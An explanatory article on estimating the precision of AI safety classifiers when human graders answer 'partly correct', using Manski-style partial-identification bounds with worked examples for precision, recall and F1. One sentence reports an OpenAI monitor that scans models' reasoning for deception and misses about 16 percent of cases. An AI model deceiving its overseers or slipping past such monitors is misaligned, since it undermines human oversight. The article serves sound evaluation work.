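# Bounding the precision of a safety classifier when graders answer "partly correct"

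## Precision, three-way grading and what the data can settle

A safety classifier is a program that labels text going into or out of an AI model when the text falls under a category of harm. Companies run classifiers alongside their chatbots to block a reply before the user sees it, route a conversation to a human reviewer, or count how often a kind of harm turns up. Many classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, but some are language models that apply a written policy instead. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes one of these language models and says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform it. A flag is a positive label that a classifier puts on a model output, such as "harmful medical advice".

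Precision is the share of flags that are right. Medicine calls it positive predictive value, the share of people testing positive who have the disease. To estimate precision, a team draws a random sample of flags, and human graders check each one against a rubric (also called a codebook), the written rules for what counts as a right flag. The fraction of the sample that passes is the estimate. It can vary a great deal from label to label within one classifier. The *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used a classifier to sort reports of AI incidents under a list of security risks, and checked its precision with 323 human verdicts. Precision ranged from 93 percent for the best category to 13 percent for the worst.

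Recall is the share of all truly harmful outputs that the classifier flags. Precision does not measure missed harm, because a precision audit covers only items the classifier flagged. Suppose two chatbots each yield 200 flags, of which 180 are right. Precision is 90 percent for both, even if the classifier missed 20 harmful replies from one chatbot and 20,000 from the other. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, one blinded coder checked only messages that the model had already labelled; the paper leaves a sample that includes unlabelled messages to future work. User reports also miss many harms, which is why *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) uses probability samples to estimate how much harmful content people see. AEI, a think tank in Washington, reports 81 percent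 precision and 84 percent recall for an OpenAI monitor that searches the written reasoning of the company's models for deception. So about 19 in 100 of its flags were false alarms, and it missed about 16 in 100 of the real cases.

### A third answer

All of this is easy to calculate when graders answer yes or no. Many teams also allow "partly correct", which gives a three-way verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "partly correct". A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is a firm verdict.

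Suppose a team grades 200 flags and gets 150 correct, 30 partly correct and 20 incorrect. The measured precision of the same classifier then depends on how the team treats the 30 partly correct flags. Precision is 75 percent if they count as wrong, 90 percent if they count as right, and 88 percent if the team drops them and divides 150 by the remaining 170.

The same thing happens in published work. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) looked for information that disappears when software translates a conversation from one AI provider's format to another's, and pairs of human raters reviewed the candidate faults. Of 28 candidates where the loss was avoidable, the raters confirmed 23, rejected one and disputed four. Precision is 95.8 percent (23 of 24) if the disputed cases are left out and 82.1 percent (23 of 28) if they stay in the denominator, a difference of almost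 14 percentage points. The paper reports both figures.

A team could avoid the trouble by banning the middle answer, but would then lose information about raters' doubt. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider a rater who finds both yes and no reasonable but has to choose one, so the record doesn't show the doubt. They propose adding a "Maybe" option, defined to mean that both answers are reasonable. They also compared ways of choosing an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human grader, to rate toxic comments. The judge ranked best by the usual methods performed 34 percent worse than the one they chose after allowing for ambiguous items.

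Some classifiers have a middle category of their own. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025), can label a text safe, unsafe or "controversial", meaning that its harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. Users can choose to count controversial texts as unsafe or as safe. For the largest version, counting controversial prompts as safe raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 68.9 to 82.8 on the ToxicChat benchmark, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis. Neither way of counting is right in general, because benchmarks follow different policies. "Partly correct" is harder to interpret than "controversial" because it is a person's verdict on a classifier's label rather than a classifier's label for a text.

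### What "partly correct" can mean

"Partly correct" often has no definition, unlike the "Maybe" of Guerdan and colleagues, and a grader may choose it in at least five situations.

| What the grader has in mind | Example | Is there a yes-or-no truth? |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript lacks the evidence | A flag for harmful medical advice on a reply that approves "the dose in your photo", when the log does not include the photo | Yes: the dose was dangerous or it was not |
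| The rubric is vague | A flag for offensive language on a reply that quotes a slur to explain its history | Not until someone completes the rule |
| The label joins two claims and only one holds | A flag for "dangerous advice without a warning" on dangerous advice that does carry a warning | Yes, provided the rubric requires both parts |
| The harm type is right and the severity wrong | A flag for "severe self-harm content" on a passing, mild mention | Only if the rubric fixes whether severity counts |
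| Reasonable graders read the text differently | A flag for harassment on a joke that some readers find affectionate and others cruel | Possibly none |

Only the case of the missing photo has a definite answer that may be hidden from the grader. The photo showed some dose, and that dose determines the answer even if the grader never learns it. OpenAI used a middle answer of this kind in the factual accuracy tests for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where a language model with web access marked each claim true, false or unsure. "Unsure" describes what the checker knows, whereas "partly correct" might describe what the grader knows, a gap in the rubric, or the flag itself.

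With the joined label, the grader knows all the facts about the reply. On the ordinary reading of the label the flag is wrong, and a grader who answers "partly correct" describes the parts accurately but doesn't judge the whole. Some datasets can cause the same confusion. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, note that many safety datasets pair a user's prompt with a model's reply but carry only one safe-or-unsafe label. Even when the instructions are to judge the reply alone, people may judge the whole exchange.

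The slur example in the table adapts one of theirs, in which a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether quoting such language to teach about it breaks the ban. Whoever owns the rubric has to decide, because closer study of the transcript won't settle the question. After that, the flag is right or wrong like any other. Severity is similar, except that harm comes in degrees. A team might reasonably decide that a flag with the right harm and the wrong severity is half right, and that forcing a yes or no would lose information.

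Reasonable people also read some texts differently. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values and individual habits predict their safety labels better than their demographic group does. Its analysis found that culture matters even in general safety datasets that weren't designed to bring out cultural disagreement. If so, recruiting graders in another country could change some verdicts without anyone making a mistake. Categories can also overlap. The *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis* gives the example of a deepfake that gets past a content filter, which could count as a filter bypass, misinformation or weaponized abuse, though the classifier has to pick one. A team can still get a yes-or-no answer in such cases, for example by defining the truth as whatever most of its users would answer, but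 it then has to decide whose reading counts, because the transcript doesn't settle that.

Oesterling and colleagues warn that disagreement caused by vague wording is often hard to distinguish from disagreement caused by conflicting values, because clarifying a rule usually means taking a side. They also note that some graders disagree because they misunderstand the task. Vague rules call for clearer wording, conflicting values for deliberation, and misunderstandings for better training and quality control. A form that records only "partly correct" doesn't separate these causes, so we can't tell how many of the 30 flags with that grade have a definite answer.

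### Two kinds of uncertainty

The 200 graded flags leave precision uncertain in two ways, and more grading helps with only one of them.

Sampling error arises because the team graded only some of the flags, and a different 200 would have given slightly different counts. In the example, it is roughly six percentage points either way around the 75 percent figure. It would be about six tenths of a point with 20,000 graded flags, and zero if the team graded every flag.

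Grading more flags does not reduce the uncertainty from the partly correct verdicts. If the team grades 20,000 flags and the proportions hold, 3,000 will be partly correct, and precision will still lie between 75 and 90 percent, depending on how the team counts them. The same range would remain if the team graded every flag the classifier ever raised. Econometricians call this an identification problem. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Charles Manski credits the formal distinction between identification problems and sampling error to a 1949 paper by Tjalling Koopmans. Koopmans supposed that the researcher already knows the full distribution of the observations, as if from an endless sample, and asked what remains unknown. Molinari (2020) keeps the same separation throughout her survey of the field, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. Manski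 writes that more data cannot solve an identification problem, though better data may reduce it. For the flags, better data could mean the missing photo or a second round of grading under a clearer rubric.

Both kinds of uncertainty appear in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026), which estimates what share of the security rules developers write for Claude Code, a coding agent, matches a control already built into the product. Under the strictest standard for a match, the estimate was 4.4 percent, with sampling error putting it between 2.6 and 6.7 percent. Under looser standards, it rose to about 16 percent. Labelling more rules would narrow the sampling range but would not settle how close a match has to be.

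### The missing outcome

Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has worked on identification problems of this kind since the late 1980s. His approach is partial identification: finding the range of values consistent with the data and stated assumptions when these do not pin down a single value. The simplest case is a survey with a yes-or-no question that some people do not answer. Let *y* = 1 stand for a person whose true answer is yes. Let *z* = 1 stand for a person who responds and *z* = 0 for one who does not. The overall share of yes is then a weighted average of the two groups:

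$$P(y=1) = P(y=1 \mid z=1)\,P(z=1) + P(y=1 \mid z=0)\,P(z=0)$$

The survey shows how many people responded and how they answered, but not P(*y* = 1 | *z* = 0), the share of yes among people who did not respond. That share could be anything from 0 to 1. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) sets it to 0 to get the lowest possible overall share of yes and to 1 to get the highest. The difference between these bounds is P(*z* = 0), the fraction of people who did not respond.

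That distance can be very large. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) analyzes a presidential poll from the summer of 2024 with 1,532 respondents and a response rate of about 1.4 percent. Among respondents who named either of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of sampling error of about 2.5 points. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the true figure could be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 99 percent. A much larger poll with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

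Pollsters avoid this result by assuming that people who didn't answer resemble those who did, perhaps after some weighting. Dropping the 30 "partly correct" verdicts makes the same assumption about flags. The 88 percent figure is correct only if those flags are right as often as the flags with firm verdicts, which is hard to believe because graders set them apart when something about them looked off. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a principle Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

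So a partly correct verdict resembles an unanswered survey question. The grader gave a yes-or-no answer for 170 flags but not for the other 30. Those 30 are 15 percent of the total, which is why the range for precision, from 75 to 90 percent, is 15 points wide.

The comparison with polling fits the missing photo best. A voter who hangs up on a pollster still has a preference, but the ambiguous joke may have no correct label to discover, and its range covers the rulings a team might make. Treating "partly correct" as a missing answer also discards whatever the grader noticed when reading the flag. The comparison takes the 170 firm verdicts at face value, too, although a human grader can give a firm verdict that is wrong. When OpenAI had people check its LLM judge's factual verdicts, they agreed with the judge 75 percent of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, the company concluded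 that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

A team can handle the 30 middle verdicts in four main ways. It can report only the bounds, here 75 and 90 percent. It can resolve the cases before counting them, by finding the missing evidence or fixing the rubric and then asking the graders again. It can give partial credit, counting each half-right flag as half a correct flag. Or it can use a statistical model of how often graders make mistakes to produce a single estimate.

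## Reporting best-case and worst-case bounds

A team that reports only the bounds gives two precision figures for its classifier, 75 percent and 90 percent, without choosing a number between them. The lower figure treats every partly correct verdict as wrong (the strict count), and the upper figure treats them all as right (the lenient count). Both take a minute to compute, so most of the disagreement is about whether a range is worth reporting.

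### The case for a range

Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, recommends first working out the widest range allowed by the data and knowledge of how they were collected, then adding assumptions, weak ones first, to see how far each one narrows the range. Researchers who want a single number usually choose assumptions strong enough to produce one, but by the law of decreasing credibility, stronger assumptions make the result harder to believe. The law doesn't identify which assumptions are believable.

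The wide range is useful partly because people can agree on it. Suppose a product manager thinks nearly all of the 30 partly correct flags are fine, and a safety lead thinks nearly all of them are mistakes. They won't agree on a precision of 88 percent, but both can accept a range of 75 to 90 percent and know that they disagree only about those 30 flags. Manski calls such a range a domain of consensus.

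Manski also argues from honesty that scientists who want people to trust what they know should say what they don't know. He thinks the usual incentives discourage this, because colleagues reward strong findings and the public rewards simple answers. He calls the result "incredible certitude", meaning exact figures that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. In his *Acceptance speech* for a BBVA Foundation award, Manski (2026) listed the harm this does to public policy, including a failure to recognize the value of research that would improve knowledge. Similarly, an audit team that reports 88 percent precision may give nobody a reason to look for the missing photo.

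### Deriving the bounds

The derivation applies the survey formula to flags, treating firm verdicts as answers and "partly correct" verdicts as nonresponses. Precision is the sum of two parts, one from each group of flags, by the law of total probability.

Suppose graders check *n* flags and find *c* correct and *p* partly correct. The share of firm verdicts is (*n* − *p*)/*n*, and the share of those that are correct is *c*/(*n* − *p*). Their product, the first part of the sum, is *c*/*n*. The only unknown is the share of partly correct flags that are really right. Call it *r*. The second part of the sum is *r* times *p*/*n*, so

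$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{n} + r\,\frac{p}{n}, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

Setting *r* to 0 and then to 1 gives the bounds:

$$\frac{c}{n} \;\le\; \text{precision} \;\le\; \frac{c+p}{n}$$

With 150 correct and 30 partly correct verdicts out of 200, precision is 0.75 + 0.15*r*, which ranges from 0.75 to 0.90. The width of this interval is *p*/*n*, the share of partly correct verdicts, and doesn't depend on *c*, the number of correct ones. A much worse classifier with 60 correct, 30 partly correct and 110 incorrect flags would also get an interval of width 0.15, from 0.30 to 0.45.

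These bounds are sharp, which means that nobody can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. Each of the 30 flags graded partly correct is either right or wrong, so there are 2³⁰ possible assignments, and all of them fit the graders' record of 150, 30 and 20 equally well. If *k* of the 30 are right, precision is (150 + *k*)/200, which ranges from 75 to 90 percent in half-point steps. The verdicts give the team no reason to rule out any of the assignments, so it can't rule out any of these precision values.

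Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived this kind of bound for outcomes that a researcher observes for only some people. His example is a study of homelessness in Minneapolis by Piliavin and Sosin, who interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later. They located 64, of whom 21 then had a home. The 42 men they could not find are like the partly correct flags, so the share of men who had left homelessness lies between 21/106 and 63/106, or 20 to 59 percent. Dropping the missing men would give 33 percent, but that figure is right only if the missing men were housed as often as the men who were found. The researchers located only 14 of the 31 women, so the range for women was wider, at 10 to 65 percent.

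In a follow-up, *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990), Manski took the same approach to comparing treatments. We can't observe how a patient who got treatment A would have done on treatment B. If the outcome is survival, the range for the survival rate under A is as wide as the share of patients who did not get A, and likewise for B. With two treatments, those widths add up to 100 percentage points, and the data alone can't show which treatment is better. By comparison, if 15 percent of the verdicts in an audit are partly correct, the range for precision is only 15 percentage points wide.

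The precision bounds assume that every firm verdict is right and that each partly correct flag is either right or wrong. If graders pass bad flags or fail good ones, true precision can lie outside the interval. The endpoints can hold without the second assumption, because Manski proves the bound for the average of any quantity with a known minimum and maximum. If a partly correct flag could be worth 0.5 or 0.7 of a right one, the average would still lie between 75 and 90 percent.

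The values between the bounds may not all be possible. Suppose all 30 flags concern replies that quote a slur to explain its history, and the rubric's owner is about to decide whether quotation counts as offensive language. That decision will settle all 30 flags the same way, so precision will be either 75 or 90 percent. The bounds are still correct, but no value between them, such as 82 percent, is possible.

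### The complaint that bounds are too wide

Manski wrote in 1988 that econometricians generally thought bounds were hard to estimate and rarely informative. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting error figures were too large to be useful.

Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, make the same complaint about classifiers. They hid 10, 20 or 30 percent of the labels in test data, computed best-case and worst-case values for precision, recall and other measures, and judged the bounds "clearly too loose to be of use to a practitioner". They prefer to estimate the probability that each missing label is positive, fill in the labels at random many times according to those probabilities, and report the distribution of the results. In their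 experiments, this distribution was generally in the right place, even when a label's value affected whether it was missing.

The result depends on the probabilities, though. Dervovic and Cashmore usually take them from a calibrated model, one whose predicted 20 percent chances come true about 20 percent of the time. For a user who wants to assume less, they suggest a probability of one half for each missing label. The 30 partly correct flags are then treated like 30 fair coin tosses, which land heads between 10 and 20 times in about 96 percent of cases, so precision would appear to lie between 80 and 85 percent. Nobody has reviewed the flags again, so the range has shrunk from 15 points to five entirely because of the assumption that the flags are like separate coin tosses. If one ruling will settle all 30, that assumption excludes both of the values that precision could take.

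The complaint about width is fair for some intervals, but it isn't a reason to think that precision is near the middle. The interval doesn't support any value inside it more than another, so a reader who sees "75 to 90 percent" shouldn't treat 82.5 percent as the best guess, as one might with a margin of sampling error. Whether 15 points is too wide depends on what the team has to decide.

### What extra assumptions buy

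Manski presents the widest bounds as a starting point and expects researchers to then add assumptions they can defend. Some options for the 200 flags are as follows.

| Assumption about the 30 partly correct flags | Range for precision |
|---|---|
| None, beyond each being right or wrong | 75.0 to 90.0 percent |
| They are right no more often than flags with firm verdicts | 75.0 to 88.2 percent |
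| At least half of them are right | 82.5 to 90.0 percent |
| Both of the previous two | 82.5 to 88.2 percent |
| They are right exactly as often as flags with firm verdicts | 88.2 percent |

The assumption in the second row is fairly easy to believe, because graders held these flags back from a plain "correct" for some reason, but it removes less than two points from the interval. Assuming that at least half are right removes half the interval, though a sceptic could reasonably ask why the share should be at least half. The last row gives the single figure that a team gets by dropping the partly correct verdicts, and it needs the strongest assumption in the table. Manski notes that assumptions of this type, about the missing outcomes alone, are non-refutable, which means that no pattern in the 200 verdicts could prove them wrong. Someone would have to re-examine the 30 flags to test them.

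Comparing groups can also narrow the range. Manski's example has three doctors whose patients' survival rates, after allowing for missing outcomes, lie between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the three groups of patients have the same true survival rate, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6.

Assigning flags to graders at random can make this kind of assumption believable. Suppose two graders get 100 flags each. The first marks 78 correct and 14 partly correct, for a range of 78 to 92 percent. The second marks 72 correct and 16 partly correct, for a range of 72 to 88 percent. Together they give the same totals as before, 150 correct and 30 partly correct, for a range of 75 to 90 percent. Because the flags were assigned at random, both halves should have about the same true precision, which must lie in both graders' ranges, between 78 and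 88 percent. This narrows the interval from 15 points to ten. With only 100 flags per grader, the sampling error of about eight points would exceed that five-point gain, so the method suits large audits.

This assumption, unlike those in the table, can fail visibly. If one grader's range were 78 to 85 percent and the other's 88 to 95, no single precision would fit both. In a large random split, that would mean at least one grader was giving wrong firm verdicts, or the two were applying different standards. The second explanation is quite likely where reasonable people read a text differently, as with the joke that some find affectionate and others cruel.

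### Recall and F1

Precision is easier to bound than recall because its denominator is fixed. The team graded 200 flags, and ruling that a doubtful flag is right adds one to the numerator without changing that total. Recall's denominator is the number of truly harmful outputs, which can change with every ruling on an ambiguous item.

In *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023) give formulas for precision, recall and F1 that all start from the share of items that are both flagged by the classifier and truly in the category. Precision divides this share by the share flagged, recall divides it by the share truly in the category, and F1 divides twice this share by the sum of the other two. They compute bounds for classifiers trained without reliable labels, including a hate-speech detector, and treat the share truly in the category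 as known, so the denominators are fixed and only the numerator needs bounds. A team with ambiguous items among its unflagged outputs doesn't know how many outputs are harmful, so it can't fix the denominators for recall and F1.

To bound recall, the team must also grade outputs that the classifier did not flag. Suppose, to keep sampling out of it, that graders check a whole batch, and that a flag is right exactly when the output is harmful. Among the unflagged outputs they find *m* that are definitely harmful and *q* that are ambiguous. Let *s* be the number of the *p* partly correct flags that are right, and *t* the number of the *q* ambiguous unflagged outputs that are harmful. Then

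$$\text{recall} = \frac{c+s}{c+s+m+t}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2(c+s)}{n+c+s+m+t}$$

Increasing *s* raises both measures. It adds to the top and the bottom of each fraction, but neither fraction can exceed 1, so the addition to the top matters more. Increasing *t* only adds to the bottom, and lowers both. The worst case therefore has *s* = 0 and *t* = *q*, and the best case has *s* = *p* and *t* = 0:

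$$\frac{c}{c+m+q} \;\le\; \text{recall} \;\le\; \frac{c+p}{c+p+m}$$

$$\frac{2c}{n+c+m+q} \;\le\; F_1 \;\le\; \frac{2(c+p)}{n+c+p+m}$$

Dervovic and Cashmore describe the same two extremes using an oracle that fills in the missing labels. In the best case, every label it fills in agrees with the classifier, and in the worst case, every one disagrees.

In an example batch of 1,000 outputs, the classifier flags 200. Graders mark 150 of those flags correct, 30 partly correct and 20 incorrect. Among the other 800 outputs, they find 40 harmful, 20 ambiguous and 740 harmless.

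| How the ambiguous items turn out | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged ones harmless, unflagged ones harmful | 75.0% | 71.4% | 73.2% |
| All harmless | 75.0% | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| All harmful | 90.0% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| Flagged ones harmful, unflagged ones harmless | 90.0% | 81.8% | 85.7% |

The first and last rows give the bounds. A team could easily report the two middle rows instead, by calculating both metrics once with every ambiguous item treated as harmless and once with every one treated as harmful. This gives the correct bounds for precision but not for recall. Recall is 78.9 percent when the ambiguous items are treated as harmless and 75.0 percent when they are treated as harmful, a gap of about four points when the full range is over ten. Treating them as harmful sounds lenient to the classifier, yet it gives the lower recall.

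However, the middle rows are sometimes the right ones to use. If all 50 ambiguous items quote slurs for teaching purposes, a single ruling will make them all harmful or all harmless, so the outcomes in the first and last rows are impossible. If each item is ambiguous because a different photo is missing, the items can be resolved independently, and the full range remains possible. The verdict "partly correct" doesn't record which case applies.

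Ambiguity among unflagged outputs can widen the bounds on recall much more in a real deployment, where those outputs vastly outnumber the flags. Suppose a chatbot produces a million replies and the classifier flags 20,000, with the same proportions of verdicts as before. Of the 980,000 unflagged replies, 0.4 percent are definitely harmful and 1 percent are ambiguous. Those 9,800 ambiguous replies are more than three times the number of partly correct flags. Precision still lies between 75 and 90 percent, but recall could be anywhere from 52 to 82 percent.

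F1 is affected in the same way. In *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) give an example with ten items, four of them truly positive. One classifier flags six of the ten. Only three items have known labels, and one of these is a positive that the classifier flagged. Its F1 is 0.2 if it flagged none of the other three positives and 0.8 if it flagged all three. A second classifier, which flags only three items, scores 0 in the first case and 0.86 in the second, so even the ranking of the two can change. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also caution that a possible extreme may not be probable, which applies to every bound in this section.

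### Ambiguity-aware bounds

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) show in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that similar bounds can cover texts that may have no true label. They study research that sorts large numbers of speeches or articles into categories. They argue that some texts have more than one defensible label under any usable codebook, though they also found that a clearer codebook reduced disagreement.

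Their "ambiguity-aware bounds" start from an average over *N* texts, such as the share of speeches that mention taxes. Let *Ŷᵢ* be the label, 0 or 1, that a person or a language model gave to text *i*. Let *Aᵢ* = 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't. Then the average has a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*, which differ by the share of texts that are ambiguous:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\hat{Y}_i\,(1-A_i), \qquad U = L + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}A_i$$

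The lower bound gives every ambiguous text a 0 and the upper bound gives every one a 1. If the texts are flags, with 1 meaning right and "ambiguous" meaning partly correct, the interval again runs from *c*/*n* to (*c* + *p*)/*n*. Manski holds that one value in the interval is true and the researcher doesn't know which, whereas Nakamura and colleagues use the interval to cover the results that defensible readings of the texts would produce. They object to averaging over those readings because the average depends on how much weight each reading gets.

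To use the formula, a team must know which texts are ambiguous, but no team can read a whole corpus to find out. Nakamura and colleagues propose having several language models label every text and treating disagreement among them as a sign of ambiguity. One measure of disagreement is Gini impurity, which equals 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) when a share *pᵢ* of the models answer yes for text *i*. It is 0 when the models all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

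The evidence for this proxy is good but not conclusive. Thirteen models and three human coders labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. In the seven studies where the humans were more consistent, average Gini impurity among the models was 0.075 on texts where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. In the other seven, it was 0.085 and 0.239. Five specialists also labelled texts from two of the studies. They agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60 percent of the time on the texts where the models agreed least. That comparison used only 20 texts per study, but it suggests that the models disagree about texts that specialists also find hard.

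A proxy can still miss ambiguous texts or mark clear ones, so Nakamura and colleagues correct it with a random sample that people review. Let *Âᵢ* be the proxy's answer for text *i*. Let *Sᵢ* = 1 if the text is in the reviewed sample, which happens with probability Pr(*Sᵢ* = 1). The corrected value is

$$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A}_i + \frac{S_i}{\Pr(S_i=1)}\,(A_i - \hat{A}_i)$$

and it replaces *Aᵢ* in the bounds. For a text that nobody reviewed, the second term is zero and the proxy stands. For a reviewed text, the formula takes the difference between the person's judgment and the proxy's, and multiplies it to stand in for all the texts that nobody reviewed.

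Suppose a classifier has raised 20,000 flags, and a proxy, disagreement among language models, marks 2,000 of them (10 percent) as ambiguous. People review a random sample of 200 flags and find 30 ambiguous, where the proxy had marked 20. The proxy is ten short, and each reviewed flag stands for 100, so the correction adds 1,000. The estimate becomes 3,000 ambiguous flags, or 15 percent. Only the average of the corrected values is meaningful, since a reviewed flag that the proxy wrongly marked as ambiguous gets 1 − 100 = −99. Because the sample is random, the average is right in expectation even if the proxy is poor. A poor proxy makes the estimate noisier, so the team needs to review more flags.

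The method treats the reviewers' judgments as the standard for what is ambiguous, so their mistakes affect the interval. Marking a clear text as ambiguous makes the interval wider than it needs to be, while missing an ambiguous text can make it too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore tell reviewers to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a defensible alternative. This protects against false precision, but a cautious enough reviewer could make any interval too wide to be useful.

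#### The UN speeches

Nakamura and colleagues tried the method on a 2022 study by Arias of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. The study argues that the five permanent members of the Security Council gain from moving the subject to the council, where they have more control, and that small island states may resist because they would lose influence. To test this, someone has to decide whether each passage about climate change presents it as a security issue.

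Many passages are hard to classify. One speaker calls climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival", which sounds like the existential threat in the study's definition. But the definition also requires a sign that the matter belongs with the Security Council, and the passage has none.

The three researchers wrote a new codebook, independently classified a random sample of 200 speech segments, and noted whether the codebook allowed another defensible label for each. One of them, who had reviewed the literature on the subject, then rechecked every segment that any of them had called ambiguous or that they had labelled differently. They ended with 24 ambiguous segments, or 12 percent of the sample. Seven open-weight language models labelled all 4,525 segments. The majority vote determined each label, and disagreement among the models served as a proxy for ambiguity.

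The quantity of interest here is a regression coefficient, which measures how much more or less often a group of states uses security language after allowing for things like wealth, population and military spending. In an ordinary linear regression each coefficient is a weighted sum of the labels:

$$\hat{\beta} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i Y_i$$

The weights *wᵢ* depend on the countries' characteristics and the years, not on the labels, so the researchers know them in advance. Changing a segment's label from 0 to 1 moves the coefficient by exactly *wᵢ*. For the upper bound, they label ambiguous segments 1 if the weight is positive and 0 if it is negative, and they reverse these labels for the lower bound. They then apply the same correction from the reviewed sample.

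The researchers compared the bounds with two standard methods. One runs the regression directly on the models' majority labels. The other corrects those labels by treating the human majority label as the truth. Both gave much more precise estimates than the bounds. But defensible choices about the ambiguous segments could reverse the sign of the estimated coefficient, so a group of states that seemed to favour security language could seem to avoid it.

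A comparison between groups is more sensitive to ambiguity than a single share, because the extreme cases can resolve ambiguous segments in opposite ways for the two groups. Suppose 12 percent of segments are ambiguous in each group, and the strict counts show security language in 30 percent of the first group's segments and 22 percent of the second's. If all the ambiguous segments in the second group count as security language and none in the first do, the shares become 30 and 34 percent, and the second group has the higher share. A team comparing a classifier's precision on English and Spanish replies would face the same problem.

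The extremes in the UN case may be further apart than any real coding would produce, because they require similar passages to get different labels depending on which country was speaking. If the codebook's owner decided that "a grave threat to humankind's survival" counts as security language, the ruling would apply to France and Fiji alike. The bounds are safe because they let each ambiguous segment go either way, but consistent rulings might produce a narrower range. Nakamura and colleagues see the bounds as a supplement to a good codebook, and accept that they may not be very informative when ambiguity is widespread.

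### When any defensible answer counts as right

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, also propose an interval, but for a different quantity. They ask whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may take it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no. A Dutch rater may know "Cheesehead" as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Both answers belong to what they call the valid response set, the set of answers that are correct under at least one reasonable interpretation.

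Most evaluations combine the raters' answers into one "gold label" and count how often the model matches it. Guerdan and colleagues define true performance as how often the model's answer is in the valid response set. In a test on synthetic data, gold labels underestimated true performance, and the gap widened as the share of items with several valid answers grew. For example, a model that answers yes about the Cheesehead sentence loses a point if the gold label is no, even though yes is a defensible answer.

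Working out the valid response set for every item would take a lot of work, but two proposed bounds on true performance require less information. The prevalence bound requires only an estimate of how many items have more than one valid answer, which a team can get from a random sample. The partition bound also requires knowing which items those are, and a team might identify them by picking the ones on which raters disagree most.

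A simplified example shows why the second bound is narrower. Suppose a model matches the gold label on 150 of 200 items, the gold labels are always valid answers, and 60 items have two valid answers. If the team knows only the number 60, all 50 misses might be among those items, so true performance could be anywhere from 75 to 100 percent. If the team also knows which 60 items they are, and the model missed the gold label on 20 of them, only those 20 misses could be valid answers, and the range shrinks to 75 to 85 percent. Guerdan and colleagues likewise found the partition bound much narrower in their synthetic test.

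If "partly correct" means that both yes and no are reasonable, the valid response set contains both answers, so all 30 partly correct flags count as right. Precision is then 90 percent, with no interval to report. Not flagging those texts would have been equally correct, because "not harmful" is also a valid answer.

That definition may be fair for judging whether a model understood an ambiguous instruction. It is less suitable when a flag blocks a reply, because a user loses something when an affectionate joke is blocked, even if another reader would have found it cruel. The definition also doesn't help with the missing photo, where only one answer is valid and the grader doesn't know which.

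## Settling the partly correct cases before counting

A team can go back to the 30 partly correct flags and decide whether each one is right, instead of reporting a range from 75 to 90 percent. The argument for doing this is that software acting on a flag either blocks the reply or lets it through. The company has therefore already decided which ambiguous replies to block, perhaps without noticing, and its auditors should check the flags against a standard that someone chose deliberately. On this view, a wide interval mostly means that the rubric is unfinished. If graders can't tell whether quoting a slur to explain its history breaks the rule, the rule's owner should tell them, and publishing bounds lets the owner postpone that decision.

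Teams settle the cases by rewriting the rubric, asking another grader, fixing the line by policy, or dropping the unclear cases from the count.

### Rewriting the rubric

Nakamura and colleagues provide good evidence that unclear rules cause much of the disagreement. From their 14 political science studies, they picked one on how bureaucracies inform leaders in international crises. Coders had to decide whether a text discussed the adversary's domestic politics. The three human coders, doctoral students and the paper's authors, had agreed poorly. They then labelled the same texts again using a new codebook they had written, with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases.

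They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the coders' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The new codebook raised alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Most of the recent language models also agreed better with the humans, although two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

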